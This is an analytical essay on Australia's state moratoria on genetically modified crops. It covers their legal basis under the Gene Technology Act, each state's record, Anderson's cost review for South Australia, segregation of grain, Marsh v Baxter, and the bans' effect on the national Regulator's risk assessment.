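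Because section 21 refers to the purpose of the designation, not its results, the state would not have to prove that the overseas buyers exist or would pay more. In their 2006 *Statutory Review of the Gene Technology Act 2000*, Timbs, Adams and Rogers found no evidence of adverse effects on markets and concluded that the moratoria were doing more harm than good. They urged the governments to recommit to a consistent national scheme, including on market questions. But their finding had no legal effect on the bans, and each state could still reach its own view of the market.

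If the state banned the same canola because it believed the oil was dangerous to eat, ministers could not recognise the area under the marketing provision, and the Regulator could continue to license the crop. The state would also be abandoning the division of work that the national scheme depends on.

It is less clear that a court would strike the law down. A farmer could still obey both governments by not planting, and section 16 does not limit its protection to marketing laws. The licence holder would probably argue that a state cannot prohibit a crop for a danger that the national Regulator has examined and dismissed. The licence holder would have a stronger case than against a marketing ban, because the state would be deciding a question the Regulator had already decided and could not rely on section 21. But it might still lose, because Parliament worded section 16 so generously.

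The federal government's options would depend on how the state had made the ban. If the state had put it in its matching gene technology law without the other ministers' agreement, the federal minister could withdraw recognition from that law. The government could then list the ban in regulations, which would expose it to section 109. If the state had passed a separate Act and left its matching law alone, the federal government probably could not do this. So the rule against health-based vetoes, which people often describe as a legal limit, depends partly on political agreement.

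Finally, suppose the law refers only to export markets, but every politician who speaks for it in parliament talks about cancer. A court would start with the words of the Act. Australian judges can consult parliamentary speeches, but they use them mainly to resolve unclear wording, and a clause stating a marketing purpose is clear. Legislators may also support the same bill for different reasons. The ban would probably survive unless its details showed that it was aimed at health, for instance by exempting canola grown for fuel but not for food, even though both could contaminate an export cargo.

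The marketing limit is therefore easier to enforce against a law's contents than against its supporters' motives. The limit would still affect how the state ran the ban. Any officials who could grant exemptions would have to ask whether a grower could keep GM and non-GM grain apart, and they could not openly demand new toxicity tests. Other ministers who suspected a pretext could try to amend the 2003 Principle so that it no longer recognised the area. The Regulator could then disregard the designation, but farmers who planted the crop would still face the state's own penalties.

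## How the state bans were imposed, renewed and lifted

New South Wales (NSW) passed its moratorium law in June 2003, a month before Bayer received its federal licence. The law banned the growing of a particular GM food plant, or a class of them, only after a minister published an order in the state gazette. According to the Independent Panel's *Gene Technology (GM Crop Moratorium) Act 2003 Review* (2007), the minister made an order against Bayer's InVigor canola on 22 July and another against Monsanto's Roundup Ready canola on 19 December. Both orders came within days of the federal licences, so farmers had no season in which they could lawfully sow either crop before it was banned.

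### The New South Wales ban in operation

The NSW Government's *Gene Technology (GM Crop Moratorium) Act 2003*, as it stood in 2018, punished only growers who knew they were growing a licensed GM food plant or were reckless about it. They faced up to two years in prison, a fine of 500 penalty units, or both. If a laboratory confirmed that a suspect plant was GM, the minister could order its owner to destroy the crop and could forbid the planting of named species on that land for a time. The owner paid for the test and the destruction, and had 14 days to appeal to the Supreme Court. Anyone who suspected an illegal crop had two days to report it. The Act also protected landholders from lawsuits over GM plants that had spread onto their land by accident.

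The minister could exempt research trials from the ban. An advisory council helped assess exemption requests. Its members came from farm groups, grain handlers, a conservation group, research bodies and the biotechnology industry. By September 2007 the minister had issued eight exemption orders for small trials, but drought prevented all but three of the trials.

The ban also had to allow for accidental mixing, since a bag of ordinary canola seed might contain a little GM seed. In December 2005 the NSW Government issued *Exemption Order Number 8*, which covered traces of Monsanto's canola in seed for sowing.

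The Act was due to lapse on 3 March 2008 unless parliament extended it. In July 2007 the minister appointed three people to review it: a former deputy premier, an agricultural scientist who was also a lawyer, and the chair of the advisory council. They had to decide whether the market and trade worries of 2003 were still valid.

The panel received 1,365 submissions. Supporters of the ban argued that non-GM canola could be sold anywhere and that, without the ban, growers would lose a premium over Canadian canola. The Network of Concerned Farmers added that grain receivers had no workable test for Bayer's canola at the point of delivery. Opponents pointed to Canada's continued dominance of canola exports and to the limits the industry had adopted in 2005 for accidental GM content. The panel expected GM canola to have little effect on markets for most growers and recommended lifting both orders.

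### Canola becomes the exception

The government accepted the panel's conclusion on canola but not its plan for later crops. The panel wanted the minister to be able to ban a newly licensed crop until the industry showed it could handle that crop. In December 2007, Parliament instead banned every licensed GM food crop unless the minister had approved it, and extended the Act to July 2011.

An industry representative had to apply for the approval. The minister could grant it only if the industry had identified what its main markets required, including how much accidental GM content they would accept, and could meet those requirements. If buyers wanted GM and non-GM grain kept apart, the industry needed a way to separate them. It also had to show that it could obtain any import approvals.

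An expert committee had 28 days to advise on these points, and on whether another state or territory already permitted the crop. The minister then had two weeks to decide, or slightly longer after asking the committee for more information. The minister had to publish reasons for an approval, but nobody could challenge the decision in court. An approval ended automatically if the federal Regulator suspended or cancelled the crop's licence. Otherwise, the minister could revoke it only if the industry no longer met the criteria.

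The canola industry applied for approval at once. The minister approved GM canola on 14 March 2008, according to the NSW Government's *GM canola*. The general ban on other GM food crops remained in place, and parliament later moved its expiry date to 1 July 2021, when the government let it lapse.

### The record by state

The other states used similar tools under different names. The table's main sources are CropLife Australia's *State Regulation of GM Crops* (2021), which is a summary by the industry's lobby group, and the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Legislation*, which lists the state laws.

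| Jurisdiction | Moratorium law | How the ban worked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Gene Technology (GM Crop Moratorium) Act 2003 | Two canola orders in 2003; general ban from December 2007 | Canola approved 14 March 2008; Act expired 1 July 2021 |
| Victoria | Control of Genetically Modified Crops Act 2004 | Moratorium with an expiry date | Expired in 2008 |
| Western Australia | Genetically Modified Crops Free Areas Act 2003 | Order covering the whole state | Canola exemption in 2010; repeal effective 28 October 2016 |
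| South Australia | Genetically Modified Crops Management Act 2004 | Regulations covering the whole state | Mainland ban ended in 2020; Kangaroo Island's remains |
| Tasmania | Genetically Modified Organisms Control Act 2004 | Statewide moratorium, begun in 2001 before the Act | Runs to 16 November 2029 |
| Australian Capital Territory | Gene Technology (GM Crop Moratorium) Act 2004 | Canola orders in 2004 and 2014 | In force, with no end date |
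| Queensland | None | None | Never banned |

Queensland already grew GM cotton, which Australian farmers had planted since 1996. The Northern Territory had no moratorium either.

### Why most of the bans ended

Expiry dates forced governments to decide whether to continue their bans, but renewal was always an option. South Australia renewed its ban in 2008, 2014 and 2017, with the 2017 renewal extending it to 2025. The dates mattered most in New South Wales and Victoria, where they coincided with independent reviews that found the industry ready.

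Victoria and New South Wales also moved together. Tribe wrote in *Ascendancy of agricultural biotechnology in the Australian political mainstream* that both governments announced in late 2007 that they would let their canola bans expire. This fairly describes Victoria, but New South Wales replaced its canola orders with a wider ban and then exempted canola. Moving together probably made the decision easier, because neither state had to be the first in the region to risk its non-GM reputation.

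The Labor Party's defeat in the 2008 election was decisive in Western Australia. In 2010 the new government exempted GM canola from the state's ban, and farmers then expanded their plantings considerably. But an exemption depended on the minister of the day, and in February 2014 two Greens senators called for the moratorium to return. Repealing the Act removed that uncertainty, along with the need for a state exemption for each new crop. The main grower organisations supported the repeal.

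Steve Marsh, an organic farmer in Western Australia, lost his certification after GM canola turned up on his land, and sued the neighbour who had grown it. The state's Supreme Court rejected the claim, and Marsh was appealing when Tribe wrote.

Party politics explains less than the Western Australian case suggests. Labor governments kept the bans in South Australia and Tasmania, but Labor also governed Queensland without a ban. A Liberal government extended Tasmania's ban in 2019.

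South Australia also changed government when Labor lost the 2018 election, and the new minister commissioned a review from Kym Anderson, an economist at the University of Adelaide. By then, neighbouring states had grown and sold GM canola for a decade, which gave Anderson evidence that nobody had in 2003. South Australia was the only mainland state that still had a ban, so its grain should have earned more if a GM-free label was valuable. Anderson found no such premium, according to a summary by the law firm Thomson Geer on the website of Chambers, a legal publisher. The review also found that the ban had discouraged investment in research, particularly once neighbouring states had dropped theirs.

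### South Australia's offer to its councils

Anderson found one exception, on Kangaroo Island off the state's coast. Producers there could show that they earned a premium because the island was GM-free, according to *Reviews and consultation of GM crops*, a page by the state's primary industries department (PIRSA). They sold grain to buyers in Japan who wanted non-GM supplies. The government therefore proposed to lift the ban everywhere except on the island.

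In December 2019, amendments to the government's bill delayed the repeal, according to *South Australia Lifts Ban on GM Crops* by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology. The two main parties reached a compromise in May 2020. It gave each mainland council six months to apply to keep its area GM-free, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Farm groups back South Australia plan to allow GMO crop cultivation* (2020).

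A council had to satisfy two conditions. People in its area had to be already receiving a marketing or trade advantage from GM-free status, and a ban had to be the only way to secure that advantage. A council whose farmers could get the same price by keeping their own grain separate would fail the second condition.

Eleven councils applied. The state's GM Crops Advisory Committee advised that none had provided enough evidence, and on 2 November 2020 the government announced that all the applications had failed.

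No council could document a benefit after some sixteen years of GM-free status, which is a long time for a premium to appear. This does not prove that the bans had never been worth anything to the mainland, because the conditions were much stricter than those the state had set for itself. In 2003 the state needed only to fear that buyers might leave, but in 2020 a council had to prove that its producers were already gaining from GM-free status. Districts that hoped to build a GM-free brand in the future, or only wanted to avoid a loss, could not qualify.

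### Why Tasmania and the capital territory kept theirs

Tasmania has always justified its ban as a way to protect its GMO-free brand. An early extension lasted five years. A later Labor government promised a ban with no end date, to give businesses a reason to invest in marketing, according to SBS's *Tasmania extends GMO crop ban*. But the ban later had an end date again, and Barnett (2019), then primary industries minister, announced a bill in *Boosting Tasmania's GMO free brand* that extended it by ten years.

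Between full reviews, Tasmania now periodically publishes an "Environmental Scan" of gene technology, markets and consumer opinion, which can trigger an early review. The latest scan, in April 2025, found no new evidence to justify one, according to *Tasmanian Gene Technology Policy*, a page by the state's environment department (NRE Tas). People who want to end Tasmania's ban therefore have to produce new evidence, whereas in South Australia the councils had to produce evidence to keep one.

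Under Tasmania's ban, landholders also needed permits or exemptions for decades for sites where companies had trialled GM canola between 1998 and 2000. In July 2026 the primary industries minister, Pearce (2026), announced simpler rules for 77 sites because canola seed does not survive in soil indefinitely. Landholders whose sites qualify no longer need routine inspections, but must still report any suspected GM canola plants.

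The Australian Capital Territory, which consists mainly of the city of Canberra, kept its ban with much less effort than New South Wales, where the ban would have ended if politicians had done nothing. The territory's government had promised a three-year moratorium in June 2003. In May 2006, Kerces (2006) reported in *Squabbles over end of GM moratorium* that the canola orders would expire within a month and that the chief minister seemed unwilling to extend them. Yet the orders are still listed on the territory's legislation register. The ACT Government's *Gene Technology (GM Crop Moratorium) Act 2004* (2004) expires only on a date that the minister fixes by written notice, and no minister has fixed one.

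The territory's three orders ban only particular GM canolas. Two apply to the canolas licensed in 2003, and the third, from 2014, applies to a cross between them. CropLife Australia describes the ban as covering all GM crops, but a different GM food crop would remain lawful until the minister made another order. CropLife doubts that the territory will ever grow GM crops on a commercial scale.

In December 2025 the territory republished its moratorium law after an amendment. The ACT Government's *Statute Law Amendment Act 2025* (2025) made mostly minor and technical changes to many laws, and the moratorium remained in force. An amendment the previous June had more practical effect, because it spelled out who must receive notice when the minister orders a grower to destroy or hold a crop, and who may ask a tribunal to review the order.

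### When the definition of a GM crop changes

A ban on GM crops also depends on what the law counts as GM, which national rules largely determine in Australia. If the federal government decided that a type of plant no longer needed a GM licence, the New South Wales ban stopped covering it, without a vote in the state parliament.

The most important change of this kind concerned gene editing. In SDN-1 (site-directed nuclease 1), scientists use an enzyme to cut a plant's DNA at a chosen place and let the cell repair the break by itself. The repair often leaves a small change, which may switch a gene off. In SDN-2 they also add a short DNA template to guide the repair, and in SDN-3 they use a template to insert a longer stretch of DNA.

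Since 8 October 2019 the national regulations have not treated SDN-1 organisms as GMOs. Barnett announced that Tasmania would regulate them anyway to protect exporters who relied on the state's GMO-free status. The Tasmanian Government's *Public comment sought on new biosecurity (SDN-1 Modified Organism) regulations* explained that some markets might still consider these organisms GM. The state used biosecurity rules to control the plants.

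Tasmania gave up this position on 13 April 2026. The 2025 scan had found growing acceptance of SDN-1 in Australia and abroad, and most people and groups that officials consulted favoured following the national rule. Pearce (2026) said Tasmania was the last Australian jurisdiction to accept the technique and that its main trading partners did not treat the results as GM. Dairy farmers and poppy growers welcomed the decision. The moratorium did not change, so Tasmania can still call itself GMO-free while its farmers grow gene-edited plants.

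Pearce said that SDN-1 organisms contain no foreign DNA and "therefore" are not GMOs. But under the national regulations, which the University of Adelaide reproduces, an organism counts as GM if scientists added a template to guide the repair, even if the finished plant contains no foreign DNA. According to the review *Beyond GMOs*, Brazil does use the test Pearce described, and treats both SDN-1 and SDN-2 plants as non-GM if they carry no foreign DNA. An SDN-2 plant without foreign DNA could therefore be non-GM in Brazil but a GMO in Tasmania.

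Yusoff's statement that the federal government repealed the 2019 change a year later does not fit this record. The Australian Government's *Gene Technology Amendment (Minor Measures) Regulations 2025* (2025) altered other items in the list of organisms that are not GMOs but left the SDN-1 exclusion unchanged. *Beyond GMOs* still described the exclusion as current in 2026, and Tasmania changed its policy that year to match it. Yusoff may have been misled because federal law automatically repeals amending regulations once they have taken effect, without undoing the amendments.

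The 2025 regulations changed which organisms count as GMOs. Some organisms stopped counting as GMOs as soon as the changes began. Others could become GMOs a year later, because an exclusion that had covered organisms in general would cover only microorganisms.

The SDN-1 exclusion may not be settled either. In February 2026 CropLife responded to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's plan to rewrite the national regulations. It complained that after more than eight years of review, the government had still not clearly promised to avoid new obligations for exempt or lightly regulated products. CropLife wanted the regulations to exclude any organism that contains no novel DNA and could have arisen through conventional breeding. If the government adopted that test, some plants that Tasmania still bans as GM would no longer be GM under national law, and the state would again have to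 decide whether to follow.

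## What the bans cost and what they earned

In *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium*, Anderson (2019) used other states' experience with GM canola to estimate what the moratorium had cost South Australian growers and to check whether GM-free status had brought them better prices. The government had asked only about trade and the economy, so his cost estimate excludes health and environmental effects, though he discussed some of them.

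Anderson estimated that the ban cost canola growers $11 million to $33 million from 2004 to 2018. He expected it to cost them at least another $5 million if it lasted until 2025, but growers avoided most of that because the mainland ban ended in 2020.

### The cost to canola growers

The estimate uses gross margins, meaning a crop's income minus the costs that vary with how much a farmer grows. Anderson used 2018 prices to compare Roundup Ready canola with triazine-tolerant canola, the most common non-GM type in the state.

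| Per hectare | Non-GM canola | GM canola |
|---|---|---|
| Price per tonne | $526.00 | $500.00 |
| Yield in tonnes | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Income | $710.10 | $750.00 |
| Costs that differ | $206.50 | $208.25 |
| Income minus those costs | $503.60 | $541.75 |

GM growers spend less on seed and weed control, but they pay Monsanto a fee of $16 a hectare and are assumed to pay more for freight because fewer sites would accept their grain. These differences nearly cancel out, so the GM crop's advantage of $38 a hectare comes almost entirely from its higher yield.

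He then assumed that GM canola would spread evenly over five years to 10 per cent of the state's canola area and stay there, roughly as it had in New South Wales and Victoria. With 225,000 hectares of canola a year, the GM crop would total 292,500 hectares over the fifteen seasons. At $38 a hectare, the loss is about $11 million.

The $33 million figure uses the same area but a gain of $113 a hectare. Anderson got that gain by lowering the non-GM yield to 1.20 tonnes, South Australia's actual average since 2004, while leaving the GM yield at 1.50 tonnes, which he had derived from national yields and Victorian trials. This is hard to justify, since whatever held down non-GM yields in South Australia would probably have held down GM yields too. Applying the original 10 per cent gap to the lower yield reduces the gain to about $36 a hectare and the total to just under $11 million.

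Tim Whetstone, the minister who commissioned the review, quoted only the upper estimate of the cost, $33 million, and omitted the lower estimate of $11 million. His press release, *Independent GM Moratorium report released*, first gives the cost as "at least $33 million" and later as "up to $33 million". Anderson's formal finding also gives only the upper figure, and the lower one appears elsewhere in the review.

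Even the upper figure comes to only $2.2 million a year, in a state whose canola crop was worth about $150 million at the farm gate in 2016–17.

Including some of the omitted factors would raise the estimate. Better weed control in GM canola can help the next crop, a benefit that might have been worth $0.3 million to $0.9 million a year, although extra segregation costs could have offset up to $0.3 million of that. The 10 per cent ceiling looks low for later years, because GM varieties made up about 46 per cent of the national canola crop by 2024. Anderson calculated that a new canola rich in omega-3 oil could raise the 2019–2025 loss to $25 million if it sold for as much as non-GM canola, or $53 million if it sold for 5 per cent more.

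LabOnline's *New report calls for end to GM moratoriums* describes an earlier estimate that Australia would forgo $1.5 billion to $5.8 billion by 2015 if the bans continued while its competitors adopted GM crops. This is far higher than Anderson's figure, but the two can't be compared directly because the estimate covered GM crops across the whole country. Such forecasts depend heavily on how many farmers switch. A 2007 forecast by the consultancy ACIL Tasman assumed that GM varieties would take 80 per cent of the canola area within eight years and sell at the same price as non-GM canola, but neither happened.

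Running a ban also costs governments money. Anderson cites a Tasmanian assessment that extending the state's moratorium to 2019 would cost a net $1.5 million, 70 per cent of it in regulatory costs to the state government.

### What a premium for non-GM canola proves

Buyers pay more for non-GM canola. At Kwinana, a port in Western Australia, the difference averaged $32 a tonne, or 6 per cent, from 2011–12 to 2017–18. Paull (2019), in *A Review of the Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food*, calculated a gap of 7.2 per cent from slightly later prices at two Western Australian ports, and counted this "price penalty" for GM canola as a reason to keep South Australia's ban.

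But for nearly all of this time, farmers in Western Australia could grow either kind. Non-GM growers therefore earned the $32 premium without a statewide ban. To show that a ban pays, we would need to compare the price of non-GM grain from a state with a ban to the price from a state without one.

Suppose non-GM canola sells for $526 a tonne in both states and GM canola for $500. A South Australian who grows non-GM canola gets $526 under the ban, and would still get $526 if the state lifted the ban and grain handlers kept the two crops apart. The $26 difference matters to a grower deciding whether to plant GM canola, who may accept the lower price in return for a higher yield. The ban earns non-GM growers money only if it keeps the price of their canola higher than it would be without the ban.

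Anderson looked for a price advantage in grain and found none. From 2012 to 2017, wheat, barley and canola delivered to South Australia's main port sold for no more than in Victoria or Western Australia, and if anything for slightly less.

Anderson also looked at exports to the European Union, which has some of the strictest rules on GM imports. From 2012 to 2017, South Australia sent an average of 72 per cent of its canola exports there, compared with 71 per cent for Western Australia and 69 per cent for New South Wales. Victoria's share was only 56 per cent, which Anderson included in a table but did not discuss. Western Australia is the best comparison because its farmers had taken up GM canola the most. But the yearly shares vary a lot. South Australia's was 16 percentage points below Western Australia's in 2014 and 20 points above it in 2015. The figures show no steady advantage for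 South Australia, though variation this large could hide a small one.

The price test has a similar weakness. Freight and competition between buyers also affect port prices, so South Australian prices might have been lower still without the ban. Bulk grain prices are also weak evidence about wine or packaged food. A 2016 University of Adelaide study found that nine of the 20 South Australian food companies it examined made non-GM claims on their labels. Gene Ethics (2016), a group that campaigns against GM crops, cited the study as good evidence of demand for the state's GM-free food. It may well be, but a company can usually support a non-GM claim by tracing its own ingredients, without a statewide ban.

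Anderson accepted that the ban had some benefits he could not put a value on. It kept open the option of staying GM-free, it satisfied people who objected to the technology on ethical grounds, and it helped some producers' brands.

The best evidence of a benefit came from Kangaroo Island. Its Japanese customers wanted grain with no GM content at all, whereas "non-GM" grain may contain a small amount. Kangaroo Island Pure Grain, the company that sells the island's grain, can trace each delivery to a farm and keeps the grain separate on its way through Port Adelaide. The company and its buyers told Anderson that this trade depended on the island staying GM-free but could continue if the mainland grew GM crops.

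He took their word for this and gave no figure for the premium. But the island grew less than 2 per cent of the state's canola, so the state could keep the ban there and still get almost all the gain from lifting it.

### Paull's objections to the review

Paull, who has published widely on organic farming, argued that the government should reject the review entirely. He said Anderson had advocated GM crops for two decades and should not have accepted the job. As evidence, he listed four of Anderson's publications on GM crops from 2001 to 2005.

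The government could have avoided this complaint by appointing a panel with mixed views. But readers can check the cost estimate from its published assumptions, several of which lowered it, including low uptake and a lower price for GM canola. Paull's criticism is more persuasive on the public submissions.

The review received 216 submissions, of which 150 were nearly identical letters opposing GM crops, copied from a campaign website. Anderson wrote that the letters contained no evidence for their claims and that most had arrived after the deadline. Of the other 66 submissions, 39 were for removing the ban, 19 were for keeping it until 2025 and eight were less clear-cut. His formal finding that "the majority of submissions" favoured immediate removal is true only if the campaign letters are excluded.

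Paull counted every letter and reported 168 submissions for keeping the ban, 39 for scrapping it and eight undecided, which totals 215. Anderson's figures imply 169 for keeping it, but Paull was still right that most submissions supported the ban. The minister's press release was more precise on this point than the review because it limited the claim to submissions that did not come from a campaign.

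Neither count is a good measure of public opinion. Campaign letters represent people who were willing to sign, while some submissions against the ban came from organisations representing thousands of farms. Anderson mentions an online survey of 4,341 respondents in which 47.4 per cent supported allowing GM crops and 52.6 per cent thought it would harm the state's reputation for food. The number of letters also has no bearing on whether South Australian grain earned a premium.

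### Keeping the grain apart

Lifting a ban could cost non-GM growers their premium if GM and non-GM grain can't be kept apart. The Co-operative Bulk Handling Group (CBH), which handles 90 per cent of Western Australia's grain, already sorts wheat into 15 grades and barley into 13, so GM canola is one more category to keep separate.

CBH tests a combined sample of the non-GM canola at each storage site. If it finds too much GM material, it tests the samples from individual loads to trace the source. At the port, staff take another sample from every 500 tonnes and isolate any grain that exceeds the limit. Europe allows 0.9 per cent. According to the CBH evidence that Anderson cites, 0.04 per cent of loads exceeded the limit over five harvests.

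He also cites a survey in New South Wales and Victoria in which 88 per cent of respondents had received no complaints about growing or transporting GM canola. This is weaker evidence because a neighbour may suffer a loss without complaining.

Paull calls segregation a failure. He says Western Australia made it appear to work by letting "non-GM" canola contain up to 0.9 per cent GM material, so a handler could dilute a contaminated batch with clean grain until it passed. But he and Anderson are describing the same allowance. Segregation works for a European buyer who accepts 0.9 per cent but may fail a customer who accepts none, as Foster and colleagues had warned in 2003.

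### Marsh v Baxter

Steve Marsh, the organic farmer who sued his neighbour over GM contamination, needed the stricter standard. Both sides in the case, *Marsh v Baxter*, agreed that losing his certification had cost him $85,000 in organic premiums. His appeal failed in 2015, so he bore the loss.

According to Paull, the legal costs came to about $2 million, and Monsanto funded the neighbour's defence. Anderson wrote that farmers had rarely gone to court over GM contamination and usually settled the matter by talking. Lawsuits might also be rare because few farmers could afford to risk $2 million to recover $85,000, an explanation closer to Paull's view.

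Federal law offered little help. The Senate committee that examined the bill for the Gene Technology Act noted that it did not specifically cover liability for contamination, and the federal government later decided against special liability rules. Anderson saw a moral hazard in guaranteeing compensation to non-GM farmers, who would have less reason to prevent losses that someone else would cover, but GM growers also have less reason to be careful if they never have to pay for a neighbour's losses.

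A ban protects farmers like Marsh at the expense of those who would have planted GM canola. On the lower estimate, South Australian growers gave up about $750,000 a year, or roughly nine times what Marsh lost. A compensation fund might have protected organic growers more cheaply, but nobody knows how many of them would have lost their certification without the ban.

### The Productivity Commission's case for repeal

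The Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the federal government on economic and social policy, had already recommended ending the bans. Its *Regulation of Australian Agriculture* (2016) found "no economic or health and safety justification" for banning approved GM organisms. The Commission thought the evidence for price premiums was mixed, but argued that any premium would survive without a ban if farmers and handlers could keep GM and non-GM crops apart.

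This argument is strong for bulk grain, where buyers accept a little mixing, but weaker for Kangaroo Island, whose customers wanted the whole island to stay GM-free.

The Commission wanted New South Wales, South Australia, Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory to lift their bans. It also wanted every state and territory to repeal, by 2018, its power to impose a ban, so that businesses could be sure the bans would not return.

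Opponents objected most to giving up that power. In response to the Commission's draft, Gene Ethics argued that South Australia would have no way to defend its GM-free and organic markets if conditions changed. It added that gene editing was creating new kinds of organisms and nobody knew how buyers would respond to them. On this view, a ban may be worth keeping as insurance even if it earns nothing today. The argument has some merit, but a state parliament that repealed its moratorium law could pass another one later.

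Gene Ethics also complained that the draft's evidence on segregation came from industry groups, politicians and forecasts written before Victoria and New South Wales had grown any GM canola commercially. It reasonably urged the Commission to get figures from the companies that handled the grain. The CBH figures in Anderson's review later partly met this request, although CBH has an interest in showing that its system works.

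The federal government did not respond until January 2019. In its response, *Productivity Commission Inquiry into the Regulation of Australian Agriculture* (2019), it supported repeal in principle but left the decision to the states and territories. It acknowledged having little data on the bans' effects. In October 2018, federal, state and territory governments had agreed only that states and territories should give "ongoing consideration" to the bans' economic effects, value and scope.

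### Costs of differing rules

South Australian growers would have missed out on the extra income from GM canola even if every other state had banned it too. Other costs arose because the state's rules differed from its neighbours'.

South Australia also banned the transport of GM crops. Because the state lies between Western Australia and the eastern states, this obstructed trade between places where the crop was legal. Anderson expected more interstate shipments if the state lifted the restriction, particularly when a poor season left one side of the country short of grain or seed. He did not put a value on this. The federal government also warned that the bans could affect national transport routes.

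Farmers near state borders had to keep track of more than one set of rules. A manager at GrainGrowers, a national growers' organisation, called this "a real headache" in Grain Central's *Productivity report calls for scrapping of GM ban, cuts to ag regulation* (2017), though he meant state regulation in general, not just GM crops.

Lost research investment has elements of both kinds of cost. A company has little reason to develop a GM variety for South Australian conditions if nobody there is allowed to grow it. ISAAA's *Parliamentary Report Confirms Importance of Agricultural Innovation in Australia* (2016) reports that a federal parliamentary committee was similarly concerned that the bans created uncertainty and made it hard to bring GM products to market. South Australia also required state approval for field trials in addition to national approval.

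Research money could go to other states because they had lifted their bans. Bayer opened a $14 million wheat and oilseed breeding centre in Victoria in 2014, and the seed company Nuseed spent $7 million expanding its research there. Meanwhile, funding shrank at a plant genomics centre hosted by the University of Adelaide. Anderson took these examples from submissions and did not estimate how much of the change the ban had caused.

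He was asked to assess the effect on South Australia, which lost out wherever the money went. The national loss was probably smaller, because a laboratory built in Victoria instead of Adelaide still does research in Australia. The country lost only the projects that nobody carried out elsewhere and any varieties that researchers would have bred specifically for South Australian conditions.

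## Whether the bans strengthened or weakened risk assessment

The state bans did not change the Regulator's legal duties, but they could have changed how it worked. Because the states handled market disputes, the Regulator might have found it easier to judge safety on the evidence alone. Or it might have used the states as an excuse to ignore harms that a national body should examine.

On the evidence so far, the bans neither strengthened nor weakened risk assessment much. The Regulator assessed GM crops in much the same way before, during and after the canola bans. The clearest effect was to delay evidence from commercial farms by several years.

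Five tests would show a change in risk assessment:

- The range of harms assessed. Assessment becomes narrower if the Regulator leaves out a kind of harm because a state could deal with it.
- The evidence reaching the Regulator. This includes laboratory data, field trials, foreign experience and reports from farms after a crop's release.
- Independence from politics. A Regulator who delays or refuses a licence to avoid provoking state governments has lost some of it.
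- Outside scrutiny. Scientists, lawyers and members of the public can find errors, but only if they read the assessments and think their comments will matter.
- Public trust. Surveys can show whether people believe what the Regulator tells them.

Trust differs from the other four because people can trust a poor assessment or distrust a good one. It still matters because, as Tranter argued in an article on the Gene Technology Act, a country that wants the benefits of GM organisms despite widespread scepticism needs industry and consumers to have confidence in how it assesses them.

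Comparing risk assessments from before and after the bans can suggest what effect the bans had, but it can't show the effect of the power to impose them, because the Regulator has never worked without that power. The Act has let ministers recognise non-GM areas since it took effect in 2001, and the states did not ban nationally licensed canola until 2003.

### Leaving trade disputes to the states

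Tribe, who favours GM crops, thinks Australia's arrangements effectively separated politics from risk assessment. National agencies assessed the risks on the evidence and ministers set policy, which left the states free to make decisions that were "truly political, in the Machiavellian sense of the word". Yusoff, citing Tribe's earlier article from 2012, adds that this separation gives the Regulator flexibility as the science and public expectations change.

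Victoria's ban shows how the arrangement could protect the Regulator. When the premier, Steve Bracks, announced a ban on GM canola in March 2004, he accepted the Regulator's finding that the crop was safe. He justified the ban by pointing to the state's exports, which included about $2.5 billion a year in dairy products. If the law had recognised only safety objections, Bracks would have had to dispute the finding or let farmers plant the crop. With several states in the same position, the Regulator might have come under pressure to find a risk that justified a delay.

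However, the Regulator could ignore trade without the bans, because the Act's object already confined its assessment to health and the environment. It applied the same limits to crops for Queensland, which never had a ban. The argument works better as a defence of the opt-out clause. Tasmania had refused to join a national scheme that gave it no way to keep GM crops out, so without some concession the scheme might not have covered the whole country.

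The bans also staggered the adoption of GM canola, so later states could watch earlier ones. This clearly helped Anderson when he reviewed South Australia's ban.

But he drew on results about prices, yields and segregation. To improve risk assessment, somebody would have had to compare weeds or wildlife in states with and without GM canola and send the findings to the Regulator. The companies' annual reports could supply only part of that comparison.

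### Reynolds's case that everyone avoided the question

Reynolds judges the same division of work much more harshly in the law review article *Detoxification, Displacement and Deferral* (2009), arguing that federal politicians, state politicians and the Regulator each passed the difficult questions about GM crops to someone else.

On this account, the Act began with a misunderstanding. Supporters and opponents of GM crops both wanted an independent Regulator to assess risks to health and the environment and leave marketing to the states. Opponents apparently assumed that a risk assessment would weigh a crop's risks against its benefits, and that GM crops would fail. Supporters expected the Regulator to consider only "real" risks and dismiss public fears. The two sides had agreed on a procedure but not on what counted as a risk. The federal government and the Regulator later cited this agreement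 as a source of legitimacy.

The states did little to settle the matter. Reynolds writes that they passed their bans to fulfil election promises and give the community time, with little debate about the crops themselves. When New South Wales and Victoria reviewed their bans, they looked only at GM canola and its markets, and treated health and the environment as federal concerns. Tasmania and South Australia asked broader questions, including about health and the environment, and kept their bans. Reynolds makes a partial exception for Tasmania, where politicians had arguably held the debate that the other states avoided.

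Reynolds also lists subjects that the Regulator declined to consider, including the usefulness of a GM crop, the difficulty of segregation, and the spread of farming into new areas such as fragile tropical savannah. The Regulator's two main reasons were that economic matters belonged to the states and that a risk had to be "unique" to gene technology, so a harm that an ordinary crop could also cause did not count. Reynolds compares the second rule to refusing to control a GM cane toad, a notorious pest in Australia, because scientists had changed only its colour.

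In its 2007 *Risk Analysis Framework*, which explains how it assesses applications, the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR) gave two reasons for excluding economic issues. The first was that the states are responsible for economic development, and the second was that considering costs and benefits, market access or trade could compromise the scientific evaluation of risk. The first reason is the most direct evidence that the opt-out narrowed risk assessment.

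But the timing suggests that this was a justification for an existing practice, because the Regulator had already excluded market effects from the Bayer assessment in 2003. According to Reynolds, the 2009 version of the framework still excluded economic issues but no longer explained why. The "uniqueness" rule does not depend on the states, so a Regulator in a country without opt-outs could have used it to exclude the savannah.

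Reynolds thinks the Regulator misread the Act, which requires an assessment of "any risks" and does not limit them to scientific ones. Reynolds may be right about the law, but governments later chose not to broaden the assessment when they had the chance, so the narrow reading was also what they wanted.

### Harms that no regulator examined

Some losses did go unaddressed by either level of government. Karinne Ludlow described one to the Parliament of Western Australia's *Inquiry into Mechanisms for Compensation for Economic Loss to Farmers* (2018). Australia's national standard for organic exports allows no GM material. A farmer who loses certification under the Australian guidelines has to wait five years to regain it, while international guidelines suggest 12 months.

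The courts decide whether such a farmer can recover the loss. Ludlow told the inquiry that Steve Marsh's case had failed partly because the organic standards he followed were voluntary and private, so his neighbour could not have been expected to know them. She thought a standard set by law would give a future claim a better chance.

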